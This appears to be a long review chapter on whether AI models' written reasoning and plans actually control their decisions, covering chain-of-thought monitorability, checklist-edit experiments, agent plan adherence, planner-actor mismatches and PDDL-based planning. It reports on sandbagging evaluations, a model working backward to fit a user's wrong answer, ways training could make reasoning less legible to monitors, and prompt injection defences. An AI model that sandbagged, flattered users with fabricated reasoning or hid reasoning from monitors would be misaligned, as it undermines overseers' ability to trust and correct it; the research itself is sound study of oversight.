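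Bürger and colleagues also assume that an attribute with a large enough effect is a "key" factor that a good explanation should mention. They admit that this is debatable, because a minor fact could repeatedly tip close decisions. The thyroxine query is a good example. In the two prompts they print for one diagnosis, the sentence says that the patient does *not* have such a query, and deleting it might change the answer for reasons that no doctor would call a factor in the diagnosis. The patient's sex is a more convincing example of a key factor, since people often want a monitor to detect that kind of influence.

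M can also be too high. A model that claimed every attribute was influential would get a perfect score, because the experiment can't show that an attribute had no influence. Guan's group penalizes false alarms, but Bürger and colleagues doubt that this kind of experiment can identify them reliably.

The experiments also use only harmless tasks, and the largest model has 31 billion parameters because the method needs thousands of responses for every record and attribute. A larger model planning something harmful might have to reason about it at length, and then the more encouraging results from Emmons's group would be the better guide. Nobody has yet measured which level the most serious kinds of misbehavior belong to.

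### How training could change what the text reveals

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability "fragile" because it depends on how developers currently train reasoning models, mostly by rewarding the final answer. If developers start rewarding reasoning for being short or inoffensive, it may reflect less of what determined the answer. Much more training on final answers alone could also lead models away from ordinary English. And an architecture that could carry results from one step to the next without writing them down would entirely undermine the argument that models need to write out their reasoning.

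They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They don't think monitorability should always take priority, because rewarding better reasoning might make a model safer even if its written reasoning became somewhat less informative.

The evidence so far on how training affects monitorability is mixed. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitorability can fall when the reward doesn't match what the developers want.

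Even an apparent fall in monitorability can be hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, the prompt gave the model a reason to sandbag (do badly on purpose), and monitorability seemed to drop late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging by then. With only 30 responses per condition, chance differences looked like sandbagging, and the monitor lost points for failing to detect something that hadn't happened. When Guan and colleagues used separate responses to select the test cases and to score them, too few cases were left to report a result.

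Fu, Li and colleagues tried to train models to describe what influenced them, and the models' scores generally improved. But when they trained Qwen3.5-4B with one method and tested it on logic questions with suggested answers, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points, while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. The monitor may therefore have become better or worse at catching answers that the suggestions caused.

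## Whether language-model agents follow the plans they state

An agent's written plan may simply stay in the model's context, which is the text the model processes before each action. It may instead fix the *control flow*, the order in which a program runs the steps. Developers often hope that a plan in the context will work as well as one that a program enforces, and that they can steer the agent by editing that plan.

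### Editing a checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this hope on tasks where a model fills in a form before it decides, and a fixed rule determines which decision should follow from the form. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items true or false, and the grade should equal the number of true items. Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight items true for one answer and gave it a 7. The researchers then changed one of the true items to false, put the edited checklist at the start of the model's response, and had the model continue after the words "Final grade". It gave a 6, which matched the edited checklist.

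The other tasks were to judge a claim from yes-or-no answers to smaller questions, to check a statement against a table by writing a query, and to predict what a short Python function returns by tracing its variables line by line. If C is the rule, m the form and y the decision, with a star for the versions after the edit, the two tests are

```
before the edit:  C(m)  = y
after the edit:   C(m*) = y*
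```

The researchers tested twelve open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed each test, and the averages weight all models equally.

| Task | Average, before edit | Average, after edit | Qwen3-235B, before edit | Qwen3-235B, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry | 63 | 58 | 83 | 83 |
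| Judging claims | 70 | 55 | 45 | 12 |
| Checking a table | 29 | 48 | 66 | 77 |
| Tracing code | 46 | 30 | 74 | 17 |

Somov and colleagues conclude that such forms are influential context but not a dependable cause of the decision. Their main evidence is that, on three of the tasks, the share of cases that pass both before and after the edit is about 18 to 24 points lower than the share that pass before it. But passing two tests can't be more common than passing the first, and a model that occasionally fails each test will lose points even if editing the form makes no difference. On chemistry, Qwen3-32B passed 85% of the time before the edit, 86% after it, and 75% on both. If its failures on the two tests were unrelated, we would expect it to pass both about 73% of the time.

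The drop is real for claims and code. In an example from the paper, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Called with 3, it sets y to 4 and returns 8. If the researchers change y to 7 in the trace, a model that follows the trace should answer 14. But the function is still in the prompt, so a capable model can work out 8 from it. Somov and colleagues think this is why the largest Qwen models followed edited traces so rarely.

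A model that answers 8 ignores the trace but gets the program's output right. A trace in which 3 + 1 equals 7 is wrong, whereas a teacher has the authority to overrule a checklist item. The code results clearly show that the trace doesn't control the answer, but they are weaker evidence about what a model will do when a teacher overrules a grade. On the grading task, the largest model followed edited checklists as often as its own.

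The models generally followed edits that put an error into a correct form more often than edits that repaired a wrong one, which is the opposite of what a supervisor would want. But the repairs all come from cases where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases may be harder, so the two rates aren't fully comparable.

The researchers then had a program do the last step, applying the rule, so the model only had to copy the form into a tool call. For most of the eight models and four tasks, the gap between the rate of passing before the edit and the rate of passing both tests fell below 3 points. The exceptions were mainly small models that copied the form badly, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points on chemistry.

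Somov and colleagues interpret this improvement in two incompatible ways. They generally take it as confirmation that the models had found the rule hard to apply, but for code they take it as confirmation that the models had been bypassing the trace. A tool would fix either problem, so its success doesn't show which one a model had. Either way, the tool works for someone who only needs the form to control the decision.

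Stronger instructions were much less reliable. When a prompt told Qwen3-8B to treat the form as the "ULTIMATE TRUTH", the share of cases in which the model passed both tests rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% on claims. Training the model to prefer responses that follow the edited form raised the chemistry figure to 73%, but the claims figure was still only 29%.

### Measuring whether an agent keeps to its plan

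A checklist has to influence only one decision, while an agent's plan has to last through many actions and unexpected results. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three arrangements:

- **Flat ReAct.** The model chooses one action at a time and writes no plan.
- **Plan+ReAct.** The model writes a plan, which then stays in the context of the same one-action-at-a-time loop.
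- **Planning-as-Routing.** The model names a type of planning, and a program passes the task to an executor built for that type.

There are four such executors. The *predefined* executor makes a complete plan and follows it unchanged. The *sequential* executor revises the remaining steps after each result. The *hierarchical* executor divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. The *search* executor writes up to four alternative plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and has a language model judge which attempt went best. In all four, a language model still chooses the actions within each step, so the program enforces the plan's structure but not every action.

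The researchers used the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (using websites), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software).

To check whether Plan+ReAct agents followed their plans, Oota and colleagues wrote a program that compares each plan with the log of actions. It discards any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then looks for an action that matches each remaining step. The plan counts as preserved only if every step has a match and the matches occur in the planned order, though other actions can come between them. For example, one plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it took the mug, then did the rest in order, so the plan counts as preserved despite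 the extra visit. If the agent had skipped the sink because the mug was already clean, the plan would have counted as broken.

The table gives the percentage of Plan+ReAct runs that preserved the plan, overall and for three ranges of plan length.

| Tasks | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
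| ALFWorld | Gemma | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
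| WebArena | Gemma | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

Longer plans are preserved less often, but this would happen even if agents followed every step equally reliably, because a plan counts as preserved only if all its steps match in the right place. If each step has an 80% chance of doing so, a five-step plan is preserved 33% of the time and a nine-step plan 13% of the time. DeepSeek's first two figures for ALFWorld fit a constant 80% quite well, but Gemma's fall from 49.6% to 4.8% is much too steep for this explanation. Gemma's ALFWorld plans were either sequential, with about four steps, or hierarchical, with about ten. It preserved 49.4% of the sequential plans and 0.8% of the hierarchical ones, so the effects of length and plan type are hard to separate.

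The measure is also unreliable, because two people looking at the same plan and actions often disagree about whether the agent followed the plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, a score on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). Oota and colleagues find this reassuring because the program does no worse than a second person.

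Some plans don't have a single order to follow. In one example, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away, and its plan had one path for finding the tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. Carrying out all the steps of both paths in order would have made no sense. The researchers warn that such plans aren't comparable with ordered ones. PLANEX would also fail the test. In Fikes's scenario with three boxes, it skipped a push because two of the boxes were already together.

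### How much of the gain comes from following the plan

Oota and colleagues report that DeepSeek succeeded more often with their executors than when the plan was left in the context. Its success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives DeepSeek's percentage success rates in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench | WebArena | Mind2Web |
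|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan (Flat ReAct) | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| Plan in the context (Plan+ReAct) | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
| Predefined executor | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Sequential executor | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 5.3 |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 |
| Search executor | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Executor the model chose | 72.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 5.1 |

The headline figures come from the best executor for each set of tasks, which the researchers could identify only after running all four. When DeepSeek chose the executors itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld. Its choices did no better than randomly assigning the same mix of executors to tasks.

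The predefined executor comes closest here to simply making the agent follow a plan. It raised DeepSeek's success rate by about 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 on SWE-bench, but lowered it by 10 on WebArena, where a page may well differ from what the plan assumed. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld rose far more, from 15% to 52%. Gemma reached only 11% there without a plan, so it may have handled the open loop badly and needed something to keep it following the task.

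The search executor has an advantage because it tries about three plans and keeps the best attempt. To see how much this explains, the researchers ran Flat ReAct three times on each task and had the same judge choose among the attempts. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 44.0% to 52.6%, less than a fifth of the way to the 91.8% it reached with search. Qwen's rose from 53.5% to 66.4%, about halfway to the 79.6% it reached with search. Counting a task as solved if any of Qwen's three attempts succeeded gives 75.8%, nearly as high as with search.

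So extra attempts explain a good deal of Qwen's gain but not most of DeepSeek's. The rest of the gain doesn't have to come from following a plan more closely, because three rival plans will usually send the agent to three different places, while an agent making three unplanned attempts may look in the wrong cupboard each time. Giving each rival plan to the ordinary Plan+ReAct loop would help separate these explanations. Search also needs an environment that can be reset, which is possible in ALFWorld but not after an agent has sent an email to the wrong customer.

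On SWE-bench, DeepSeek did about as well with three unplanned attempts and the judge (41.0%) as with search (40.0%). The hierarchical executor did best, at 44.2%, but in the one run with reported completion figures, it finished an average of only 16% of its planned steps, and completed the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. The program controlled the order of the steps, so the plan counts as preserved by design, but DeepSeek must usually have succeeded without finishing it. Dividing the problem into smaller parts may have helped.

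Each executor also writes its own plan, so these comparisons vary both the plan and how the agent carries it out. A cleaner test would run the same plan through both the ordinary loop and the predefined executor, with a single attempt each. Poor plans don't seem to be the problem. On ALFWorld, another model rated DeepSeek's Plan+ReAct plans 2.84 out of 3 on average, as high as any executor's plans, and these scores were only weakly related to success on individual tasks.

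The results give good reason to build structure into an agent's software, at least for some models and tasks. They are much weaker evidence that agents with a plan in their context fail *because* they stray from it.

### Planners and actors that disagree about the situation

Many agents divide the work between a *planner*, a model that sets subgoals, and an *actor*, a model that chooses the actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that the actor can pursue exactly the subgoal it was given and still fail because it has the facts wrong. In one example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, the planner had a box's position right, but the actor misidentified it as one column too far to the right. The actor then pushed right twice when it should have pushed right and then up, and got the box permanently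 stuck.

To detect such cases, the researchers had each model report the state of the puzzle in a fixed format, based on the same observation and without seeing the other's report. Software then compared the reports and counted any difference as a *state mismatch*. Even when the same model played both roles, mismatches occurred at 41.6% of handovers with GPT-5.6-sol and 26.5% with Claude Opus 5. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with text, the rates fell to 2.5% and 9.6%. Li and colleagues stress that the problem didn't disappear, but for these two models, most of it seems to have been difficulty in reading images.

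They also report that 85.0% of failed runs contained at least one mismatch, while only 31.1% contained a departure from the subgoal. The first figure could be high simply because a run can have many handovers. If each handover had a 30% chance of a mismatch, 83% of runs with five handovers would contain at least one, whether or not they succeeded. To tell whether mismatches cause failures, we would need to know how much rarer they are in successful runs, or what happens when they are corrected.

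The researchers tried correcting them by adding relevant facts about the state, supplied by Claude Opus 5, while keeping the observation, the subgoal and the actor the same. When the subgoal was impossible, the actor should have handed control back to the planner. GPT-5.6-sol did so 0.4% of the time without the facts and 94.5% with them. Random values in the same format didn't help (0.1%). When the subgoal was possible, adding the same kind of facts raised the share of first moves that made progress from 32.2% to 80.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model.

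This is strong evidence that the actors failed because they lacked correct information, but it doesn't show that disagreement itself caused the failures. If the planner had also put the box in the wrong column, the two reports would have matched and the box might still have got stuck. Disagreement is useful mainly as a sign that at least one model is wrong. In the researchers' own method, software sends the conflicting items back to both models, which discuss them before the next action, without any outside source of facts. This raised success from 38.6% to 54.4% on MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks, with GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related GPT-5.6-terra as actor.

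The state reports are also text that the models write on request, so an actor could report the box in column 4 and then move as though it were in column 5. The corrections show that facts about the state affect what the actor does, but the reports may not always match the information it acts on.

### Reasoning before a driving decision

Cars and robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into actions. Developers often train these models to write out their reasoning first. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning and left the images unchanged. The model's F1 score for navigation decisions, which combines the share of its commands that were right with the share of the right commands it found, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

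The text therefore strongly affected the decision even though the camera images were still available. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from false statements in their reasoning, but they could correct themselves by writing more, which a model that must act immediately after the text cannot do. As with other edits, though, a planted falsehood may influence a decision more than the model's own reasoning would have.

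Lin and colleagues also trained models to decide first and explain afterwards. With v for the image, p for the prompt, r for the reasoning and d for the decision, the two orders are

```
think, then act:       p(r | v, p) × p(d | r, v, p)
decide, then explain:  p(d | v, p) × p(r | d, v, p)
```

When the model thinks first, its decision depends on r. When it decides first, r comes too late to matter. The researchers measure the influence of the reasoning by blanking it out and calculating

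c = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, blank)

for the correct decision d. If blanking the reasoning lowers the probability of the correct turn from 0.8 to 0.2, c is log 4, or about 1.39. For models that decide first, they give no value at all instead of a zero, because there is no path whose influence they could measure.

Models that decided before reasoning did better than models that reasoned first, in both driving and robotic manipulation. Writing out reasoning before acting helped weaker models but either made no difference to stronger ones or made them worse. The two kinds of model also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. To check this, the researchers took models trained to reason first and had them decide first.

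Developers may therefore have to choose between better driving and reasoning that controls the car. An explanation written after the decision can still be accurate, and training on explanations may have improved the decision. But a safety engineer hoping to intercept a bad turn could read the explanation only after the model had chosen that turn.

### Which departures count against the plan

Suppose the parcel robot has its usual plan in the context, with a sixth step added at the end: lock the storeroom again. The supervisor later finds that the robot didn't carry out every step. This could have happened in several ways:

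- **Adaptation.** The storeroom was already open, so the robot went in without the key.
- **State mismatch.** The storeroom was locked, but the model took it to be open, and the robot drove at the door without the key.
- **Omission.** The robot fetched the parcel and left without locking up, although it had the key and nothing prevented it.

Oota and colleagues' matching rule would fail all three runs. The logs of the first two even lack the same step, `pick_up(key, hall)`. An investigator could tell the three runs apart by rerunning the errand. If the robot fetches the key when the door is really locked, it was adapting to the open door. If it fetches the key only after somebody corrects its information about the door, the cause was a state mismatch. If it skips a step that was still necessary, even with the right information, the failure was an omission.

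Omitting a planned step is the clearest sign that an agent isn't following its stated plan. The robot had every reason to lock the storeroom and didn't, so the plan wasn't controlling that part of its behavior. Anyone who relied on the plan would believe the storeroom was locked. Omissions can be hard to notice because the parcel still arrives.

Adapting the plan is a problem only if somebody needed those exact steps. Most people would be glad that the robot didn't waste time on a key. But the supervisor may have approved the plan because taking the key creates a record of who entered the storeroom. The sensible shortcut would then defeat the purpose of the approval, and this information was available to the model only if the plan or the prompt mentioned it.

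A state mismatch suggests a problem with the model's information more than with its commitment to the plan. The plan has still failed as a forecast, because the supervisor will have predicted the robot's behavior wrongly. But stricter enforcement only sometimes helps. A program that enforced every step would have made the robot fetch the key, but it would not have helped the actor in the Sokoban example, which was already working on the right subgoal and had the box in the wrong place.

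The low figures for plan preservation combine all these cases with plans that no sensible agent would follow exactly. DeepSeek preserves 27.4% of its plans on ALFWorld, but that doesn't show that it ignored the other 72.6%. To find out how often agents leave out steps that still matter, researchers would have to check whether each missing step's result was already in place and whether the agent had the facts right.

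A developer who can't let the model skip a particular step can enforce that step without enforcing the whole plan. The program that runs the robot's loop could keep the errand from ending until the storeroom is locked, but let the model choose how to get the parcel.

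## Executable plans written by language models

A developer can also have the language model write the whole plan in a form that another program runs, such as Python code, logical formulas or a planning problem in PDDL. A deterministic tool, which always gives the same output for the same input, then produces the result.

### Programs, solvers and planners

Language models can often break a problem into the right steps and still get the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL* (2022), Gao and colleagues had a model write the steps as a Python program and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. This method was more accurate than much larger models on 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes a very similar method from 2022, Program of Thoughts, which relied on prompts written for each benchmark.

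*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) presents executable plans as a way to make explanations faithful. A model translates a question into a chain of symbolic steps with comments in English, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from the chain.

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to logic puzzles, where the solution often isn't a simple sequence of calculations. The model only describes the problem, for example by translating "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into `blue_book > yellow_book`, where each book has a position from 1 to 5. A solver then finds positions that satisfy all the constraints, and an interpreter turns them into an answer in English.

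Liu and colleagues did the same for planning in *LLM+P* (2023). A model translates the task into PDDL, a classical planner finds a plan, and the system translates the plan back into English. They report optimal plans for most of their robot problems, while language models alone usually failed to produce even a feasible plan.

The model can also propose the plan itself and have a tool check it. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans and supplying rough knowledge, as long as a sound external verifier checks the result. If the model's plan for the parcel errand left out picking up the key, VAL would report the step that fails, and the model could try again.

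Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, dispute the claim that models need external help to plan. They report that an improved prompting method beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without any external tool. Even if they are right, a supervisor can't tell from a high success rate whether a particular plan will work, which is what a verifier checks.

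CaMeL, a design from Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), uses a fixed program to protect agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between a planner model that never receives tool output and a quarantined model that reads untrusted output but makes no decisions. The planner writes the program before the quarantined model reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add steps to the program.

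### What the tool guarantees

Suppose a model M receives a prompt x and writes a program c, and a tool E runs the program:

c = M(x)

y = E(c)

The prompt can affect the result y only by changing c. If two prompts lead the model to write the same program, the results will be the same, whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand. This is the chain arrangement, prompt → program → result, and we know it holds because of how the system is built. In Zaman and Srivastava's terms, the direct effect of the prompt is exactly zero. (If the program reads data while it runs, the result depends on that data too.)

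A sound planner guarantees something more, that any plan it returns is valid for the problem in the file.

Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This combines two claims, that the formulas determine the answer and that the answer is right. Only the second depends on a correct formulation, since the answer follows from the formulas even if they misstate the problem.

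Programs also make some shortcuts visible. When a user suggested that five times the cosine of 23423 was 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward and presented 0.8 as the cosine. With an interpreter available, a model could write either of these lines:

```
print(5 * math.cos(23423))
print(5 * 0.8)
```

The line with `math.cos` prints about 3.78, whatever the user suggested, and the line with 0.8 prints 4. A reader who knows a little Python can see that the model supplied 0.8 itself instead of having the interpreter calculate a cosine. But the guarantee covers both lines, because each result follows from its program.

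### A valid plan that fails at the door

Suppose a language model has to translate the parcel errand into PDDL. It gets the rooms, the objects and the goal right. It also describes `pick_up` and `unlock` correctly, but it writes `move` like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (robot_in ?x) (next_to ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (not (robot_in ?x)) (robot_in ?y)))
```

The precondition `(unlocked ?y)` is missing. A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns:

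```
1. move(office, hall)
2. move(hall, storeroom)
3. pick_up(parcel, storeroom)
```

| Action | In the PDDL file | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| `move(office, hall)` | Applicable | The robot reaches the hall. |
| `move(hall, storeroom)` | Applicable, because the rooms are next to each other | The door is locked, and the robot can't get in. |
| `pick_up(parcel, storeroom)` | Applicable, and the goal holds afterwards | The robot never gets this far. |

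The planner worked correctly, and VAL would accept its plan given the same file. The original five-line plan is still valid in this file, since removing a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid. But it is two steps longer, so the planner returns the shorter plan. Searching for short plans therefore tends to produce plans that exploit missing preconditions.

A wrongly added precondition is easier to notice than a missing one. If the model had required an empty gripper for `unlock`, no plan would exist, because the robot has to hold the key. The planner would report this, and somebody would presumably look for the fault. When the precondition is missing, the system produces a plan without an error message.

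An independent verifier would reject the three-line plan only if its own action descriptions included the lock.

### How often the formal version is wrong

Pan and colleagues measured how often GPT-4's formulas ran and how often the ones that ran gave the right answer. When a formula didn't run, their system used an answer from chain of thought instead. All figures are percentages from before the model could revise its formulas.

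| Questions | Formulas that ran | Correct, of those that ran | Correct, whole system | Correct, chain of thought alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (synthetic deductions) | 100.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 98.8 |
| ProofWriter (synthetic deductions) | 99.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 100.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 75.3 |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 79.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
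| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 32.6 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 35.1 |

On PrOntoQA, the solver ran every formula, but about one answer in six was wrong, and the model did much better when it reasoned in English. Since the solver applies its rules mechanically, most of these errors probably came from translating the problems into formulas.

On the law school questions, only 32.6% of the formulas ran, and 60.0% of those gave the correct answer. The solver therefore accounted for 19.6 percentage points of the system's 43.0% accuracy. The other 23.4 points, more than half of the correct answers, must have come from chain of thought. Anyone who relies on the solver's guarantee would need to know which answers the solver produced.

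Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model so it could revise its formulas. On the law school questions, this raised the share of formulas that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. They explain that a formula can be valid without being correct. In one of their examples, GPT-4 confused "above" and "below" and wrote the constraint `Dan > Eve`, which produces no error message because its syntax is correct.

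More recent systems still make many errors. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn the text into a graph of facts and rules, then choose a solver to suit the problem. With Llama-3.3-70B, it got every PrOntoQA question right and 90.8% of LogicalDeduction, but only 73.6% of ProofWriter, 71.4% of FOLIO and 57.9% of AR-LSAT. The paper compares these results with chain-of-thought and Logic-LM scores that are identical to the GPT-4 scores from 2023, so the comparison is little evidence about the method itself. Some of the errors may come from a step in which a language model deletes facts and rules it judges irrelevant. If it deleted the rule about locked doors, the solver would never receive that rule.

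A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and solvers seem to make this less common. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) describes ARGOS, a method that adds missing common-sense facts to a logic problem. Its developers manually checked the reasoning behind a small Llama model's correct answers. The reasoning was sound 72% of the time with chain of thought and 85% with ARGOS. When the solver itself reached the answer, all the added information was correct. The standards for the two methods differed somewhat, because a solver's proof counted as sound if none of the added facts was false.

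Errors can also enter after the language model has finished. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) wrote a deterministic program that converts logical formulas into Narsese, the language of a reasoning system called NARS. The program converts A → (B ∨ C) into the two rules A → B and A → C, which Gabriel and Wang acknowledge are together stronger than the original. For example, "If the key isn't in the hall, it's in the office or the kitchen" would become two rules that together imply the key is in both rooms if it isn't in the hall. If the program can't translate a compound question, it uses only the first simple statement in it as the question.

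Gabriel and Wang kept an example in their benchmark only if it gave the expected answer when run. This removes many bad translations, but a translation that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason would still pass.

### Plans that models write without a planner

A model can avoid the translation by writing the actions directly. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how well this works by giving models 50 tasks in English, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. They checked every action against the task's underlying PDDL problem, which the models never saw.

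The model submits a whole plan in the *offline* version, while in the *online* version it acts one step at a time through tools and can request the current state at any time. A single inapplicable action means failure in either version. The 1,800 episodes covered four models, with six prompting strategies offline and three agent designs online.

| | Best result | How it was achieved |
|---|---|---|
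| Solvable tasks, whole plan submitted | 78% (31 of 40) | GPT-4o with chain of thought |
| Solvable tasks, acting step by step | 40% (16 of 40) | GPT-4o with a ReAct loop |

Acting step by step didn't have to be harder than planning offline, because an agent could collect the complete task description with four tool calls, work out a plan as an offline model would, and then carry it out. The researchers made sure that the budget allowed this for every successful offline plan. They suspect that the agents committed to actions too early, based on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked. Agents were instructed to query the state when unsure, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

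Inapplicable actions caused 89% of the failures offline and 84% online. Adding a *critic*, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it, hardly reduced them. Inapplicable actions ended 67% of the online episodes on solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. Another 15% of the episodes with the critic ran out of budget because every rejected proposal used up a call. The critic had the same information as the agent and couldn't query the state either.

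Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that blocks inapplicable actions. This would have turned most of the failures into errors that the agent could try to fix, although nobody knows how often the agent would have succeeded. The validator would also need a correct description of the actions. The researchers had one because they generated the English tasks from it, but somebody would have to write one for a real building.

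Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models correctly identified these as unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and they wrongly gave up on a solvable task in one of 1,440 episodes. Most of the 32 successes came from a handful of tasks. One unsolvable task includes a locked room and offers no action for unlocking it. We can infer from the results for each domain that none of the 36 combinations of model and method identified it as unsolvable. A classical planner can establish that such a problem has no plan by searching every reachable state, provided its input file includes the lock.

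The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, and ran each combination once. It excluded reasoning models because the prompting strategies were designed for models without that training. Current models may well do much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to what they can do.

### Writing actions or writing the problem

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared the two methods using newer models. A *planner* model writes the actions directly. A *formalizer* model writes PDDL, from which a classical planner finds the actions. Both produce executed plans, because a simulator carries out the list of actions until it ends or an action fails.

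The models also had to plan with missing information. In Coin Collector, the model knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. In ALFWorld, it must move a household object without knowing where the object is or how the rooms connect. A *conservative* method uses only stated or observed facts, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room and then continues. An *aggressive* method guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal and replans when an action fails.

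The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that each combination solved, when the models had no statistics about the hidden facts.

| Task | Model | Writes actions, conservative | Writes actions, aggressive | Writes PDDL, conservative | Writes PDDL, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | DeepSeek-Flash | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Coin Collector | Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
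| Coin Collector | Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 100 | 76 | 75 |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-Flash | 100 | 98 | 63 | 75 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 100 | 30 | 26 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that conservative and aggressive methods reach similar accuracy. This is roughly true, but accuracy differs much more between writing actions and writing PDDL. On ALFWorld, models that wrote actions solved nearly every problem, while Qwen solved less than a third when it wrote PDDL. Gemini did well with PDDL there, but the researchers tested it on only ten problems per method.

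On Coin Collector, the formalizers failed for different reasons. When the models had the complete map and one attempt, the conservative DeepSeek formalizer failed on 31 of 100 problems. In 30 of them, it had put the agent in the wrong room, typically by copying the starting room into a later version of the file. Almost all of Qwen's failures came from PDDL that the planner couldn't parse or solve, or that led to an unusable action. A solver can therefore fail because of a faulty problem file, even on a task simple enough for a model to do directly.

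The shortest route to the coin is usually two or three moves, so a good search algorithm helps little on these tasks. It would help more on a problem that is easy to describe but hard to solve. The researchers also didn't count hidden reasoning tokens, so the planner models may have done a lot of reasoning that wasn't measured. And when a model writes only actions, a supervisor has no description of the world to check them against.

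Another danger is that the aggressive formalizers record guesses as facts. In some runs, the researchers supplied accurate statistics, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the floor plans, and the formalizers tended to write such connections into the PDDL file as if they were certain. Ordinary PDDL has no way to mark a fact as a guess, so a supervisor who reads `in(key, hall)` can't tell whether the robot has seen the key there or the model considered the hall likely. Gemini sometimes wrote in a likely connection even after finding that it was absent.

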